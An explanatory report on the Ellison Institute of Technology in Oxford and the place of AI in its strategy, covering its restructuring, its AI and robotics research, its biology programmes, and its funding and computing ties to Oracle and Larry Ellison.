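# Artificial intelligence in the strategy of the Ellison Institute of Technology Oxford

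## What is the institute, and how has the place of AI in its plans changed?

The Ellison Institute of Technology (EIT) is a for-profit research organisation in Oxford, England. Larry Ellison, the co-founder and chairman of the American software company Oracle, founded and funds it. Most of its scientists work in biology, on crops, infectious disease and DNA engineering, and they use artificial intelligence (AI) in much of that work. Since August 2025, AI and robotics has also been one of the institute's four official areas. The European Institute of Innovation and Technology, a separate European Union body, is also abbreviated EIT.

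EIT began as a medical centre in California. When the Ellison Institute of Technology (2023) announced its Oxford campus on 12 October 2023, it traced its history to the Ellison Institute of Transformative Medicine, which Ellison and Dr David Agus had founded in Los Angeles eight years earlier to work on cancer, healthcare and public health. At the time, Los Angeles was still the "flagship" and Oxford was to be the second in a series of campuses. Oxford has since become the institute's centre, and the *About EIT* page now lists the Ellison Medical Institute in Los Angeles, which focuses on cancer and patient care, as an affiliate.

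On the same page, EIT explains that it operates commercially because problems such as feeding a growing population in a changing climate take far longer than a few years to solve. It argues that financially self-sustaining solutions are the best way to tackle them. Its companies would also fund the next round of research. Outside descriptions have been less consistent. Times Higher Education's *US tech billionaire unveils University of Oxford scholars scheme*, from October 2023, called EIT a foundation, while Fortune (2025) called it a "for-profit philanthropic organization" and wrongly placed it at the University of Oxford. Lofthouse (2026) wrote in *UNLOCK EVOLUTION…*, for the university's alumni site, that EIT is for-profit and not part of the university. Ellison has also presented it as different from ordinary charity. In a post on X that Storyboard18 reported in July 2025, he said he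 believed in giving to nonprofits and then offered the institute as one of several "additional ways" of giving back.

The university and the institute have a formal alliance, with joint appointments and scholarships. Lofthouse says the university pursues fundamental knowledge and spin-out companies commercialise particular discoveries, while EIT starts from a global problem, assembles the teams to solve it, and designs a business plan that lets the solution grow.

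Oracle is a separate company that provides EIT with computing. *Ellison to pump cash into Oxford* (Ralph, 2025), an article in The Times, identified EIT's parent as EIT Oxford Holdings, which is based in California. A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Compute is the processing power used to train and run such models. The cloud is computing that customers rent over the internet from companies with large data centres, such as Oracle.

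### AI in the four endeavours

EIT sorts its work into four problem areas, which it calls Humane Endeavours. Three of them (health, food, and energy or climate) have been on the list from the start, with small changes of wording. The fourth has changed much more, and those changes show most of the history of AI in EIT's plans.

| Date | Occasion | The fourth area | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
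| October 2023 | Oxford campus announced | Government policy and economics | Not in the list |
| February 2024 | John Bell appointed president | Government policy and economics | Not in the list |
| December 2024 | Alliance with Oxford University | Government innovation in the age of AI | The setting for government reform |
| February 2025 | Founding team announced | Government innovation in the era of AI | The same, plus a platform for all programmes |
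| August 2025 | Santa Ono appointed global president | AI and robotics | An area of its own |
| August 2026 | New board appointed | AI and robotics | An area of its own |

The 2023 announcement mentioned AI only in Ellison's personal statement. Ellison predicted that progress in AI, genetics, robotics and data science would transform most of the economy and the way people govern themselves, and wrote that the institute would prepare a generation of leaders to manage the change. Tony Blair, the former British prime minister and one of the institute's first fellows, looked forward to working with its students on how technology could "reimagine the state". The announcement presented AI as a development in the world that governments would have to respond to. The Ellison Institute of Technology (2024) listed the same four areas when it appointed Bell, then Regius Professor of Medicine at Oxford,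 as its president in February 2024.

AI entered the list of endeavours when the University of Oxford and EIT announced their alliance on 3 December 2024. The fourth endeavour was now government innovation in the age of AI. Its title no longer mentioned economics, though EIT kept economists on its staff.

Two months later AI gained a second role. The Ellison Institute of Technology's *EIT Expands Team of Field-leading Experts Spanning AI, Economics, Life Sciences* (2025), published on 19 February, introduced an Artificial Intelligence Platform, a shared group that would serve every programme. Oxford professors Chris Holmes and Cecilia Lindgren co-directed it. Danilo Rezende led its research team, and Matej Macak led an applied team that was to apply machine learning in the other programmes. Laura Gilbert, the head of AI for government, worked in Macak's team, so the platform also included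 the practical side of the fourth endeavour.

The descriptions of the scientific programmes already mentioned AI. Jason Chin's Generative Biology Institute was to develop ways to write whole genomes and to predict with AI which DNA sequences would perform a desired function. Steve Kelly's food programme would combine AI with plant breeding.

By 18 August 2025, the institute had dropped government from its list of areas. Announcing Ono's appointment, the Ellison Institute of Technology (2025) listed four areas: health (now joined with generative biology), food and farming, clean energy, and AI and robotics. It did not explain the change. Bell was still president of EIT Oxford and contributed a warm quotation to the announcement, so AI's promotion came before Bell's departure and the press reports of a restructuring.

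This change gave AI a higher rank in EIT's plans but a narrower subject. An endeavour has its own goals, while a platform mainly serves the goals of others, and EIT's goal for AI and robotics is now biological. The Ellison Institute of Technology's *Our Purpose* page, in its wording of October 2026, gives the aim as making "biological matter computable and testable", at scale and for any scientist. This is very different from reforming government. AI also keeps its older role, as the institute's *Our work* page still lists it among the cross-cutting capabilities that support the other programmes.

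### The restructuring of 2025

Ono, a biomedical scientist who had led the University of British Columbia and the University of Michigan, was supposed to work alongside Bell. Ellison announced in August that Ono, the new president, would be responsible for all of EIT's operations worldwide and that Lisa Flashner, the chief operating officer, would report to him. Bell would remain in charge of Oxford, but this arrangement lasted two weeks.

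EIT announced Bell's exit on 1 September. Its *Professor Sir John Bell steps down as the first President* quotes him calling the work "a very challenging project", because "no one has attempted to create such a vehicle for sustainable innovation before". He thought the institute had chosen programmes and recruited scientists very well, and was happy to hand over to Ono. Fortune later quoted only the words "very challenging project", which read more like a complaint without his reason.

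Newspapers reported a less friendly parting. According to Fortune's summary of a New York Times report, there were tensions over how to commercialise the research and doubts about whether Ellison would deliver the promised money. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, cited a Wall Street Journal report that Bell and Ellison had clashed over operations and staffing, including Ellison's decisions to fire senior staff. These accounts differ in emphasis but are compatible. They are also compatible with Bell's statement, since people leaving a senior post rarely mention disputes in their employer's press release.

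EIT's leaders answered some of this in public in October, when they were announcing an expansion. Times Higher Education's *Ellison invests a further £890 million in Oxford science campus* (2025) reported that the planned site would grow from 300,000 to 2 million square feet, with room for up to 7,000 employees. Ralph put the staff's concerns to Ono and Flashner. Some had complained of a "toxic" culture and of managers who hired and dismissed people quickly. Others feared that EIT was giving up on commercialising science and becoming a more traditional research institute. Ono insisted that there had been "no backpedalling" and that making an impact through commercial science would always be the founding principle. Flashner said it was natural for some people to find the change hard after 18 months of rapid growth.

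Ono's denial concerned commercial purpose. The claim that EIT had cut its programmes became more widely known about six weeks later. On 29 November Cherwell's *Larry Ellison scales back £10 billion Oxford science initiative* (2025) reported that Ellison had tightened control and reduced between 10 and 20 projects to a handful of longer-term ones, centred on AI and robotics, DNA sequencing, generative biology and plant science. Pandemic preparedness programmes were among those cut. It said EIT had also outsourced the Africa Clinical Research Network, which supports medical trials there, and eliminated its government relations unit and much of its commercial strategy team. Some of the staff working on AI in government had moved to the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation. According to the article, Bell had left after clashing with Ellison and Flashner over their "downgraded vision",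 and a former employee spoke of "a bait and switch".

Cherwell attributed this account to more than a dozen people involved, none of them named. It was probably not the first to speak to them, because Ground News' *Larry Ellison Cuts £10 Billion to Oxford Institute of Science* (2025) shows that the Spanish newspaper Expansión ran a version of the story on 24 November, five days earlier. The details are specific, though, and the replies that Cherwell printed did not dispute them. EIT pointed to its recent investments in the city and the university, and Oxford University said that the alliance "continues with real momentum". Neither addressed the number of projects.

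Later statements from EIT's side are consistent with some kind of narrowing. Lofthouse's article of January 2026, which drew on interviews with Flashner and Kelly, acknowledged "some changes to the overall programme in 2025". In August 2026 EIT credited its leaders with turning its ambitions into "focused" programmes over the previous year. The two sides largely agree about what survived. The notice of Bell's departure had listed healthcare, food security, generative biology, and AI and robotics, which is close to the handful Cherwell reported. The two sides disagree about whether to call the result a retreat. A much bigger campus does not settle that, since an institute can build more laboratories while working on fewer problems.

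AI fared well in the restructuring but did not displace the institute's other fields. Flashner told Lofthouse that Ellison chose Oxford because he was looking for a mixture of many fields and "not just an AI Institute". On Mishcon de Reya's *Oxford+ podcast* (2026) in February, Flashner discussed AI and robotics as one of four pillars, alongside medical science, clean energy and sustainable agriculture.

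### New leaders and the current programmes

Ono's presidency lasted a year. *EIT Names Board of Directors* (Ellison Institute of Technology, 2026), published on 28 August, announced a board of three to lead EIT: Flashner, Kelly, and Gil McVean, a specialist in genomics and computational biology who had led its research on pathogens. Ono gave up the Oxford and global post to concentrate on cancer research at the Ellison Medical Institute, and the announcement named no new president. The board was to expand the scientific programmes, strengthen the organisation and create "an AI and robotics ecosystem", which the announcement did not define. AI was the only scientific field named in these tasks, but none of the three directors comes from the AI group.

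A month later, on 30 September, a headline in the Ellison Institute of Technology (EIT)'s *EIT News* named Rezende and Macak as leaders of that group, now the AI and Robotics Institute (AIR). Rezende had spent more than a decade at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He was already listed as executive director in March 2026 on EIT's *AI & Robotics Institute* page for doctoral supervisors, so the September news may have confirmed an arrangement that was partly in place. By December, EIT's *AI & Robotics Institute* programme page listed both as executive directors and no longer included Holmes and Lindgren, the co-directors in February 2025, among the senior leaders. AIR's three projects, together called LifeAI, cover molecular models, automated laboratories and a cloud platform.

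In late 2026 EIT's website lists nine programmes. Four of them match the focus that Cherwell reported:

- the AI and Robotics Institute
- the Generative Biology Institute
- the Plant Biology Institute
- Materials and Devices for Life Sciences, where the chemist Hagan Bayley works on nanopores, tiny holes through which some machines read DNA

EIT announced Bayley's programme in October 2025, a month after Bell left, so the restructuring added work as well as removing it. The other five entries on the list are the Pathogen Program, Correlates of Immunity (a study of the human immune system), Lithium Air Batteries, Economics and the Africa Clinical Research Network. The list has nine entries in all, which is more than a handful, and two of them are hard to reconcile with the reports of cuts.

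One is the Pathogen Program, whose purpose EIT described in February 2025 as diagnosing infections, detecting drug resistance and stopping outbreaks from becoming pandemics. That sounds very like the pandemic preparedness that Ellison reportedly cut, but the program was still in the site menu on 26 November 2026, when EIT published *New EIT team to pioneer plant science innovation*. Perhaps EIT dropped some projects and kept the underlying research. The Africa Clinical Research Network is easier to explain, because EIT describes itself as one of the network's funders and a provider of technical support, and it could continue both after outsourcing the management.

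A menu entry is weak evidence that a programme is active. The "Prevention" entry, for example, links to the battery programme. Economics, by contrast, is clearly active, having published a major report on the British health system in November 2026. The clinic for cancer and preventive care, which had its own leader in the February 2025 announcement, is not among the nine programmes. However, EIT still says it plans a clinical facility on the campus with Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group. AI for government is also missing from the list.

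## What AI research does it do, and how is AI used in its science?

The AI and Robotics Institute (AIR) is the centre of EIT's research on AI, and the biology programmes apply AI to their own questions. AIR aims to make biological matter "computable and testable". Roughly, a molecule is computable if scientists can predict on a computer how it will behave, and testable if they can check that prediction in a laboratory. Laboratory checks are slow and expensive, so AIR is working on robots as well as models.

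### The three LifeAI projects

The first LifeAI project, on molecular models, simulation and design, combines machine learning, scientific data and methods from physics, according to EIT's *AI & Robotics Institute* page. The models are meant to predict how a newly designed molecule might behave and which designs are most worth testing. Elsewhere, EIT says it wants to use this approach to study subjects such as bacterial genomics and the structure and movement of enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions).

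The second project is about autonomous laboratories, where robots carry out experiments and software helps to choose the next ones. EIT's website cautiously says that it is "exploring" how automation can make research more scalable, and that it wants scientists to stay closely involved in directing and interpreting the work. The Ellison Institute of Technology's *Research Engineer* (2026) advertisement gives a bolder mission of "automating the entire scientific discovery workflow", from designing experiments to learning from the results. The advertisement may describe what EIT hopes the project will become rather than what it does today.

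The third project, the LifeAI Platform, is a cloud service that would make advanced laboratory automation available "to anyone, anywhere". Scientists without a robotic laboratory could presumably submit an experiment over the internet and get the data back. EIT describes the project in one sentence, without a launch date, price or list of experiments.

This programme is narrower than the one EIT described in 2025. In an information sheet for doctoral students at Oxford, EIT listed AIR's research interests under five headings. The first was a family of health foundation models, which would combine molecular, clinical, imaging and text data. It had two named parts, BioFM and PatientJourneyFM.

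| Research interest in 2025 | What it covered | Place in the late 2026 projects |
|---|---|---|
| BioFM | Molecular structures and how they move | Close to the molecular models project |
| PatientJourneyFM | Patients' data over time | Absent |
| Scientific AI | Models that reason, simulate and design across science and engineering | Present, for biology |
| Causality and decision science | Working out causes and measuring uncertainty | Absent |
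| AI agents and automation | Systems that plan, reason and speed up discovery | Automation present, agents absent |
| Imaging and simulation | Computer vision and physics-based AI | Simulation present, imaging absent |

The biggest change is that the later list leaves out patient data. A model of patient journeys would learn from the order of people's diagnoses, tests and treatments, which is a very different task from designing an enzyme. The omission may not mean that the work has stopped, because the two lists had different purposes. A sheet for prospective students might mention every interest in the group, while the later page lists only projects. Some of the broader work may also continue under another name. Cheng Zhang, who came from Meta, leads a team called CoreML, which EIT says works on multimodal foundation models (models that handle several kinds of data) for "a range of applications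 with social impact".

### How the design-and-test loop works

EIT describes its models and its laboratories separately, but together they form a loop common in this field. A model generates designs, a simulation ranks them, robots test the best ones, and the results are used to train the model further.

Suppose that scientists want an enzyme that still works at 60°C. The numbers here are purely illustrative.

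1. A generative model, trained on a great many known proteins, proposes 10,000 new designs. The Ellison Institute of Technology includes two well-known tools of this type, RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN, in the reading for one of its doctoral projects. RFdiffusion generates the three-dimensional shape of a protein's backbone, and ProteinMPNN then suggests sequences of amino acids that should fold into that shape.
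2. A fast prediction model throws out 9,000 designs that seem unlikely to fold properly. A slower simulation, based on physics, estimates how well each of the remaining 1,000 holds together when heated.
3. A standard laboratory plate has 96 small wells. The team fills 80 of them with the top-ranked designs and 8 with designs picked at random from further down the ranking. The last 8 hold controls, such as the original enzyme, whose behaviour is already known.
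4. Robots put the DNA for each design into cells, grow the cells, purify the protein, heat it and measure how well it works.
5. The team retrains the model on the results and starts again with 10,000 new designs.

Suppose only 10 of the original 10,000 designs would work. A plate of 88 designs chosen at random would have about a one in twelve chance of containing at least one of them. If the ranking is good enough to put 4 of the 10 among the top 80, the success rate on those wells is 5%, which is 50 times better than chance. The 76 failures are useful too, because they show where the model's predictions were wrong. The 8 random picks are also useful, because without them the team would never find out whether the ranking was excluding good designs.

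The loop depends heavily on the quality of the measurements. If a robot put too little liquid into the wells at the edge of the plate, the designs there would look worse than they are, and the retrained model would wrongly avoid similar designs. EIT's *Head of Experimental Data Generation*, an undated job advertisement, describes "reliable, high-fidelity experimental data" as a critical purpose of the autonomous laboratories, for EIT's own foundation models and for its partner institutes. The person hired would set quality standards and decide which results are good enough to use.

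That advertisement is also the best evidence of how far along the laboratories were when EIT wrote it. The first tasks were to be cell culture, protein engineering and protein purification. The team was small and would stay small in the near term, and its head would work at the bench, keeping the equipment running "hands-free where possible". This suggests a young laboratory with some automated equipment, far from a robot scientist.

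Other organisations have already shown parts of the loop working. Biohub, a research organisation founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, released a set of protein models in May 2026. One of them, ESMC, was trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. Researchers used another, ESMFold2, to design proteins that bind to five targets important in cancer and immunology, and the computer search took days. *Drug Discovery with AI and Robotics*, from the University Health Network in Toronto, describes LUMI-lab, a system built there that connects a pre-trained AI model and decision-making software to laboratory robots that test new molecules. One intended use is developing RNA-based medicines.

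These systems do fairly specific tasks. A general-purpose system is harder to build, and Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, still treats "robust, broadly capable autonomous laboratories" as something the field is moving towards. EIT's platform is meant for any scientist, so it would need to be general-purpose unless it starts with a small set of experiments.

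### Research on the AI models themselves

AIR also wants to improve the models that would run such a laboratory. EIT's advertisement for a research engineer, updated in August 2026, is the most detailed account of this work. It describes plans and contains no results.

EIT is interested in two broad types of model. One is the autoregressive model, which produces a sequence one piece at a time, predicting each piece from those before it. Chatbots write text this way. The same method can control a robot arm. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "move the tube to the centrifuge", and outputs commands for the arm.

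A world model instead predicts what will happen next in some environment. In a laboratory, it might predict that a tube will tip over if the gripper closes too high. EIT wants world models accurate enough to plan an experiment and test it virtually before any robot carries it out. Unlike the simulation in the enzyme example, which models a molecule, this kind would also include the robots and their equipment.

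The engineer's full job title includes the words "model ablation". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one ingredient of a model and measure the effect. The main ingredient here is the training data. For example, a team could train four copies of the same model, with recordings of laboratory robots making up 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the data and general text and video making up the rest. If the 30% version then did best on the same laboratory tasks, that would suggest the right share is close to 30%, since nothing else had changed. EIT also wants to know how the best mix depends on when in training a model is trained on the data.

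This question matters a lot for robots because recordings of them doing laboratory work are scarce compared with ordinary text and video. A model trained on too few recordings may never learn to handle the equipment, but repeating the same few too often may leave it able to cope only with the exact situations they contain.

EIT asks applicants for experience in continued training of existing models, fine-tuning on examples, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Those skills would suit a group that adapts existing models to laboratory work, but EIT does not say whether it also plans to train large models from scratch. The engineer would publish research "where appropriate", with a strong focus on practical use.

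AIR's staff have backgrounds that fit these plans. EIT says Rezende did early work on generative models and has co-authored more than 110 papers and patents. It also says that Ben Chamberlain, a research scientist, held leadership roles at the AI drug-discovery companies Isomorphic Labs and Charm Therapeutics, and that Guy Burroughes, the robotics lead, began by developing control systems for robots that maintain fusion reactors. Their past work is better evidence of what AIR could do than of what it has done. Brief searches by author and affiliation found no AIR paper from 2025 or 2026, but they were too limited to show that none exists.

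### Pathogen genomics and a published tool

The clearest published result with EIT's name on it is from its work on infectious disease, and it does not use a trained AI model. In *Characterizing the performance of an antibiotic resistance prediction tool, gnomonicus*, Westhead, Baker and colleagues (2025) tested software that reads the DNA of tuberculosis bacteria and predicts which antibiotics will fail. Growing the bacteria in a laboratory to find this out takes weeks, so a DNA test could get patients onto the right drugs sooner.

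The samples first go through EIT's Global Pathogen Analysis Service, an online system. It removes human DNA, identifies the species and finds where the sample's genome differs from a reference genome. The gnomonicus software then looks up each difference in a catalogue of resistance mutations from the World Health Organization (WHO). For each drug, it returns one of four results: resistant, susceptible, unknown or fail. "Unknown" means a relevant gene has a mutation whose effect is not established, and "fail" means there was too little DNA data to tell.

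The researchers built a test set of 2,663 samples with known laboratory results, covering 15 antibiotics. They measured the tool's sensitivity (the share of resistant samples it catches) and specificity (the share of susceptible samples it correctly clears). On the most reliable laboratory results, sensitivity was 95.6% for isoniazid and 96.4% for rifampicin, two of the main tuberculosis drugs, and specificity was just above 95% for both. The tool missed most of the resistance to some other drugs, with a sensitivity of 45% for linezolid, 21% for delamanid and 13% for clofazimine.

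A patient can carry a mixture of resistant and non-resistant bacteria, so the team set the software to report resistance if at least three DNA fragments contained a known resistance mutation, even when most fragments did not. This raised sensitivity for bedaquiline from 41% to 67% and lowered specificity by less than one percentage point.

Westhead and colleagues also compared gnomonicus with TB-Profiler, an established program. The two gave the same classification 92.1% of the time and were similarly accurate overall. The most dangerous error is to call a resistant infection susceptible, because the patient may then get a drug that does not work. Across all drugs, gnomonicus made fewer of these errors than TB-Profiler (881 against 1,096), mostly because it returned "unknown" more often. Both error rates were far above the 3% limit in an American laboratory standard, largely because of a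 few drugs. The test was not fully independent, since the WHO had used at least 1,000 of the samples to build its catalogue.

A catalogue cannot help with mutations that nobody has classified yet. Of the 1,071 "unknown" answers, laboratory tests had found resistance in 249, or almost a quarter. A trained model might make useful predictions in such cases from patterns across many genomes, but the study did not test this.

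### DNA design, vaccines and crops

AI is more central to the plans of the Generative Biology Institute (GBI). The Ellison Institute of Technology's *Generative Biology Institute* page names choosing which DNA sequences to write as one of GBI's main challenges, and AI is meant to help with that choice. It is hard partly because there are so many possible sequences. DNA has four letters, so a stretch of only 100 letters can take 4^100 forms, or about 10^60, and no laboratory could test more than a tiny fraction of them.

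GBI's approach is sequence-to-function modelling. Scientists measure what many DNA sequences do, train a model to predict function from sequence, and then search for new sequences with high predicted scores. The Ellison Institute of Technology has advertised for machine-learning scientists to do this in genome design and molecular evolution, alongside laboratory biologists who would help plan the projects. Predictions will probably be much easier for a short sequence than for a whole genome, where thousands of genes affect one another.

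This work is at an early stage. On 4 February 2026, Oyarzún (2026) was recruiting the "founding members" of GBI's machine-learning engineering team (*ML Scientist roles at Generative Biology Institute, Ellison Institute of Technology Oxford*), a year after EIT had publicly described AI prediction as part of GBI's mission. GBI named its research group leaders only in October 2026 (Ellison Institute of Technology, *Generative Biology Institute announces research group leaders*). GBI is building its own machine-learning team, although it also plans to work with AIR. Its biologists will have AI specialists close at hand, but the two groups may duplicate some of each other's work.

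EIT is also investing in AI for vaccine research. On 2 September 2025, it announced a £118 million programme with the University of Oxford. The programme relies on human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately expose healthy volunteers to a microbe under medical supervision. Some volunteers become infected and others do not. The researchers measure each person's immune response and use AI to search the measurements for a pattern that predicts who is protected.

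Immunologists call such a pattern a correlate of protection. A simple one would be an antibody level above which people rarely fall ill. A correlate would let vaccine developers judge a new vaccine early from blood samples, without waiting for thousands of people to catch the disease naturally. AI could help find correlates that involve many types of cell and antibody at once.

The main statistical danger is that challenge trials are small. With 100 volunteers and 10,000 measurements for each, some measurements will match the outcome by chance. The researchers would need to check any promising pattern in new volunteers, preferably people who were exposed to the microbe in ordinary life. A pattern can also predict protection without causing it, so a vaccine that produced the same pattern might still fail.

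EIT's food programme planned to combine AI with plant breeding. One common way to do this is genomic prediction, where a model estimates a plant's yield or drought resistance from its DNA, so breeders can choose the best seedlings without growing them all to maturity. In November 2026 EIT introduced the team of its Plant Biology Institute as experts in plant science, computational biology and biotechnology. Computational biology often includes machine learning, but EIT has given little detail about which AI methods the team uses or what they have achieved.

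### Doctoral training and the ELLIS network

EIT also pays for AI research that is less closely tied to biology. It is funding a £30 million doctoral training centre at Oxford in the Fundamentals of AI, with at least 100 scholarships over five years, or about 20 for new students each year. The centre would probably have many more students than AIR has research staff.

Students at the centre can work with EIT's researchers on foundation models, causal reasoning and scientific simulation. Causal reasoning is one of the subjects missing from AIR's current projects, so the centre could continue that work in Oxford even if AIR has stopped. EIT also funds a separate doctoral programme in generative biology, which launched in December 2025 and will train students in the field where GBI needs to recruit.

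In 2026 EIT joined Oxford's unit of ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems. ELLIS is a network of machine-learning researchers across Europe who share doctoral training and research programmes. Membership should help EIT's scientists supervise students and work with other universities.

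## How far does the AI work depend on Oracle and on Larry Ellison?

EIT's AI work depends more on Ellison than on Oracle. EIT could in principle rent computing from another company, with some cost and delay, but it would struggle to replace Ellison's money. He also controls the company that spends that money.

### Computing

The Ellison Institute of Technology (EIT) says on its *About EIT* page that its partnership with Oracle provides "substantial computing capability", high-performance computing and cloud services. High-performance computing links many processors to work on one large problem, such as training a model or simulating a protein. EIT uses these services to run an in-house AI and data platform for all its programmes. It does not disclose on that page the number of chips, the price or whether it may use other suppliers.

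The price matters because Ellison has an interest in both sides of the deal. Oracle may be giving EIT a discount, which would be a hidden subsidy for the research. If EIT pays full price, some of the money Ellison puts into science goes back to a company he chairs and partly owns. EIT's Oxford company files only the simpler accounts allowed for small companies at Companies House, the British company register. Endole's summary of those filings, *Ellison Institute Of Technology, Oxford Limited*, has no breakdown by supplier, so it does not show whether EIT pays Oracle anything.

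The best-documented use of Oracle's cloud is in pathogen genomics. On 11 September 2024, EIT launched EIT Pathogena, its online tool for analysing the genomes of tuberculosis and related bacteria. The Ellison Institute of Technology's *EIT's Pathogen Program launches genomic analysis tool, EIT Pathogena* (2024) describes the tool as "built on Oracle Inc. cloud technology". An undated EIT job advertisement on AcademicJobs' *Ellison Institute of Technology Jobs* page also credits Oracle's cloud with enabling the pathogen work.

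The connection with Oracle is older than EIT's Oxford company, which was formed in November 2021. In May 2021, the University of Oxford's *Oxford University and Oracle partner to speed identification of COVID-19 variants* (2021) announced Pathogena's predecessor, a system for analysing coronavirus genomes. Oxford supplied the software and Oracle supplied the cloud. Oxford also developed and licensed out the technology behind Pathogena, so Oracle's role is to run the software. Moving it to another cloud would take work, but EIT would not have to redevelop it. Pathogena predicts resistance using a catalogue of known mutations, so it is weak evidence of how much Oracle computing EIT's AI models use.

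At least one AI project involving EIT staff uses computers other than Oracle's. In September 2025 Lennard Lee, chief medical officer of the EIT Clinic, won 10,000 GPU hours on Dawn, a British public supercomputer, to build a foundation model for designing cancer vaccines. GPUs are the chips used to train most large AI models, and 10,000 GPU hours equals 100 of them running for just over four days. In the institute's *EIT's Dr Lennard Lee Secures UK AI Supercomputing Award*, Lee called access to high-performance computing one of the field's greatest bottlenecks, even though EIT advertises its access to Oracle.

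The award does not show that Oracle's supply was inadequate, because Oxford's Nuffield Department of Medicine presented it as an award to a university research team, and university scientists often apply for public computing time. EIT was still closely involved. *What if every patient's immune system could be guided* (2026), an article about the project, lists six of its authors, including Lee, as EIT employees. The project has since used a second public machine, Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Bristol Centre for Supercomputing receives National Infrastructure Excellence Award*. EIT's staff can therefore work on computers that do not belong to Oracle, at least in joint projects with the university, but this does not show whether EIT would pay one of Oracle's competitors.

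The amount of computing was also small by the standards of the AI industry. Renting it would cost $30,000 at an illustrative price of $3 per GPU hour. A group training large models from scratch might need hundreds or thousands of times as much computing, and would find it much harder to do without a large commercial supplier.

EIT may eventually have more computing of its own. Oxford University Innovation's *The University of Oxford and the Ellison Institute of Technology (EIT)* (2024) included "supercomputing facilities" in the plans for the campus but did not specify who would supply or run them. Oracle separately plans to invest $5 billion over five years in its British cloud business to serve customers across the country, but its announcement did not mention EIT.

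### Money

The sums attached to EIT cover different things, and some of them overlap.

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | At least £130m | Joint research with Oxford (£100m) and the AI doctoral centre (£31m) | Oxford University Innovation |
| December 2024 | More than £1bn | The original campus | Oxford University Innovation |
| September 2025 | £118m | Vaccine research at Oxford | Ellison Institute of Technology |
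| October 2025 | £890m | Expansion of the campus | Times Higher Education |
| October 2025 | More than £10bn over ten years | Talent and science programmes | Mishcon de Reya |
| November 2025 | £2bn | Total committed so far | Cherwell |

EIT plans to spend £10 billion, but Cherwell reported that people close to the institute did not consider the total guaranteed and that only £2 billion had been committed. Cherwell did not say what the £2 billion was for, but the two campus budgets add up to £1.89 billion, so most of it may have been for buildings. If so, EIT had committed very little of the money it planned for scientists and their research. In July 2026, *Will billionaire tech donors move fast and fix things in research?* (Grove, 2026) still used the £10 billion figure and put the cost of the campus at £1.9 billion, but gave no new total for commitments. None of these figures shows how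 much EIT will spend on AIR.

According to Cherwell, EIT gives the University of Oxford £20 million a year, plus a one-off £30 million for scholarships. The £20 million is only about 2% of what EIT would spend in an average year under its £10 billion plan.

Ellison has put in a lot of money, however. According to Endole's summary, the Oxford company's net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) rose from about minus £4 million to £695 million during 2024. The company reported no turnover and issued new shares twice in 2025, so the money probably came from its owner. Investors cannot withdraw share capital as easily as they can call in a loan. The company had only 45 employees in 2024, far fewer than the 7,000 its campus is meant to hold.

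Most of the company's assets were not cash. It held £68 million in the bank at the end of 2024, less than a month's spending at £1 billion a year. It was spending far less than that at the time, and Ellison could add money whenever he liked, but EIT would need him to keep doing so.

An endowment, a fund whose investment returns pay an institution's running costs, would reduce that risk. If it could safely pay out 4% a year, EIT would need an endowment of £25 billion to spend £1 billion annually. Ellison could probably afford this, since Grove put his fortune at around £300 billion in 2025. But Ralph reported in October 2025 that staff were worried about long-term funding and that no endowment was believed to be in place. EIT's leaders responded by describing the institute as Ellison's legacy, which he wanted to last "for millennia", but this statement of intent does not itself provide funding.

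Much of Ellison's wealth is in Oracle shares, so Oracle's finances matter to EIT. Oracle has borrowed heavily to build data centres for AI. *Oracle is under pressure from more than $100 billion in debt* (Gerut, 2026) described the strain in March, and by August *Larry Ellison's AI Bet Made Him Richer Than Musk* (Puri, 2026) gave a headline debt figure of $129.5 billion. Futurism reported that the shares had fallen by more than half from their September 2025 high. The fall was uneven, as *Larry Ellison's AI Fortune Keeps Growing While Oracle Cuts Jobs* (IBTimes UK, 2026) described Ellison's wealth as soaring again in June.

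Brief searches found no report that Oracle's debt or share price had affected EIT's budget. The debt belongs to Oracle, and Ellison could pay for the £10 billion plan even if his fortune halved. The greater danger is that a severe slump in the AI market could weaken both of EIT's main supports at once, leaving Ellison with less to give and Oracle with more reason to charge EIT full price for computing.

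### Control of joint research with Oxford

Endole lists Ellison and Paul Marinelli, who became a director in August 2025, as the people with control of the Oxford company. The University of Oxford's *Oxford-EIT Strategic Alliance Agreement*, an internal guide for researchers that is on the university's public website, says that Ellison or someone he chooses also sits on the alliance's board with Oxford's vice-chancellor. The board approves the broad areas of research, including AI and machine learning. A group of senior people from both organisations then approves individual projects.

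EIT pays at least the full economic cost of each project, which includes overheads such as buildings and administration. In return, it owns the results and the intellectual property, such as patents and copyright. Oxford can still use the results for teaching, research and clinical care.

Two restrictions matter particularly for AI. The first is that if Oxford trains an AI model on a dataset from a joint project, it may not give other organisations commercial access to "any iteration" of that model unless EIT agrees. For example, if a project measured how 50,000 enzymes behave and an Oxford group trained a model on the results, the group could use the model in its own research but could not sell a drug company access to it without EIT's agreement. Retraining the model on a much larger public dataset would probably not remove the restriction.

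The second is about discovery tools, such as a system that screens molecules for possible drugs. Oxford may not let another company commercialise what it finds with such a tool, again unless EIT agrees. EIT asked for this because a drug company could otherwise pay Oxford to run the tool and take the discoveries without dealing with EIT. This is a reasonable concern for a business, but the restriction also means that EIT's rights can extend beyond the tool it paid for to discoveries that others funded.

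Oxford receives extra payments if a project succeeds commercially. According to the university's guide, EIT and Oxford agree three milestones in advance, worth 10% of the project's cost for moderate success, 40% for significant success and 150% for extraordinary success. Cherwell instead reported payments of up to 120% of the funding where EIT holds the IP exclusively. The guide is probably the better source because it is closer to the contract, unless the terms have changed.

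Even if EIT paid all three milestones, Oxford would get only £4 million from a £2 million project that led to a company worth £500 million. A stake in the company could be worth far more, and Cherwell reported that the university can take stakes in companies that come out of joint research. The value of the deal to Oxford therefore depends heavily on how often it gets a stake and how large those stakes are.

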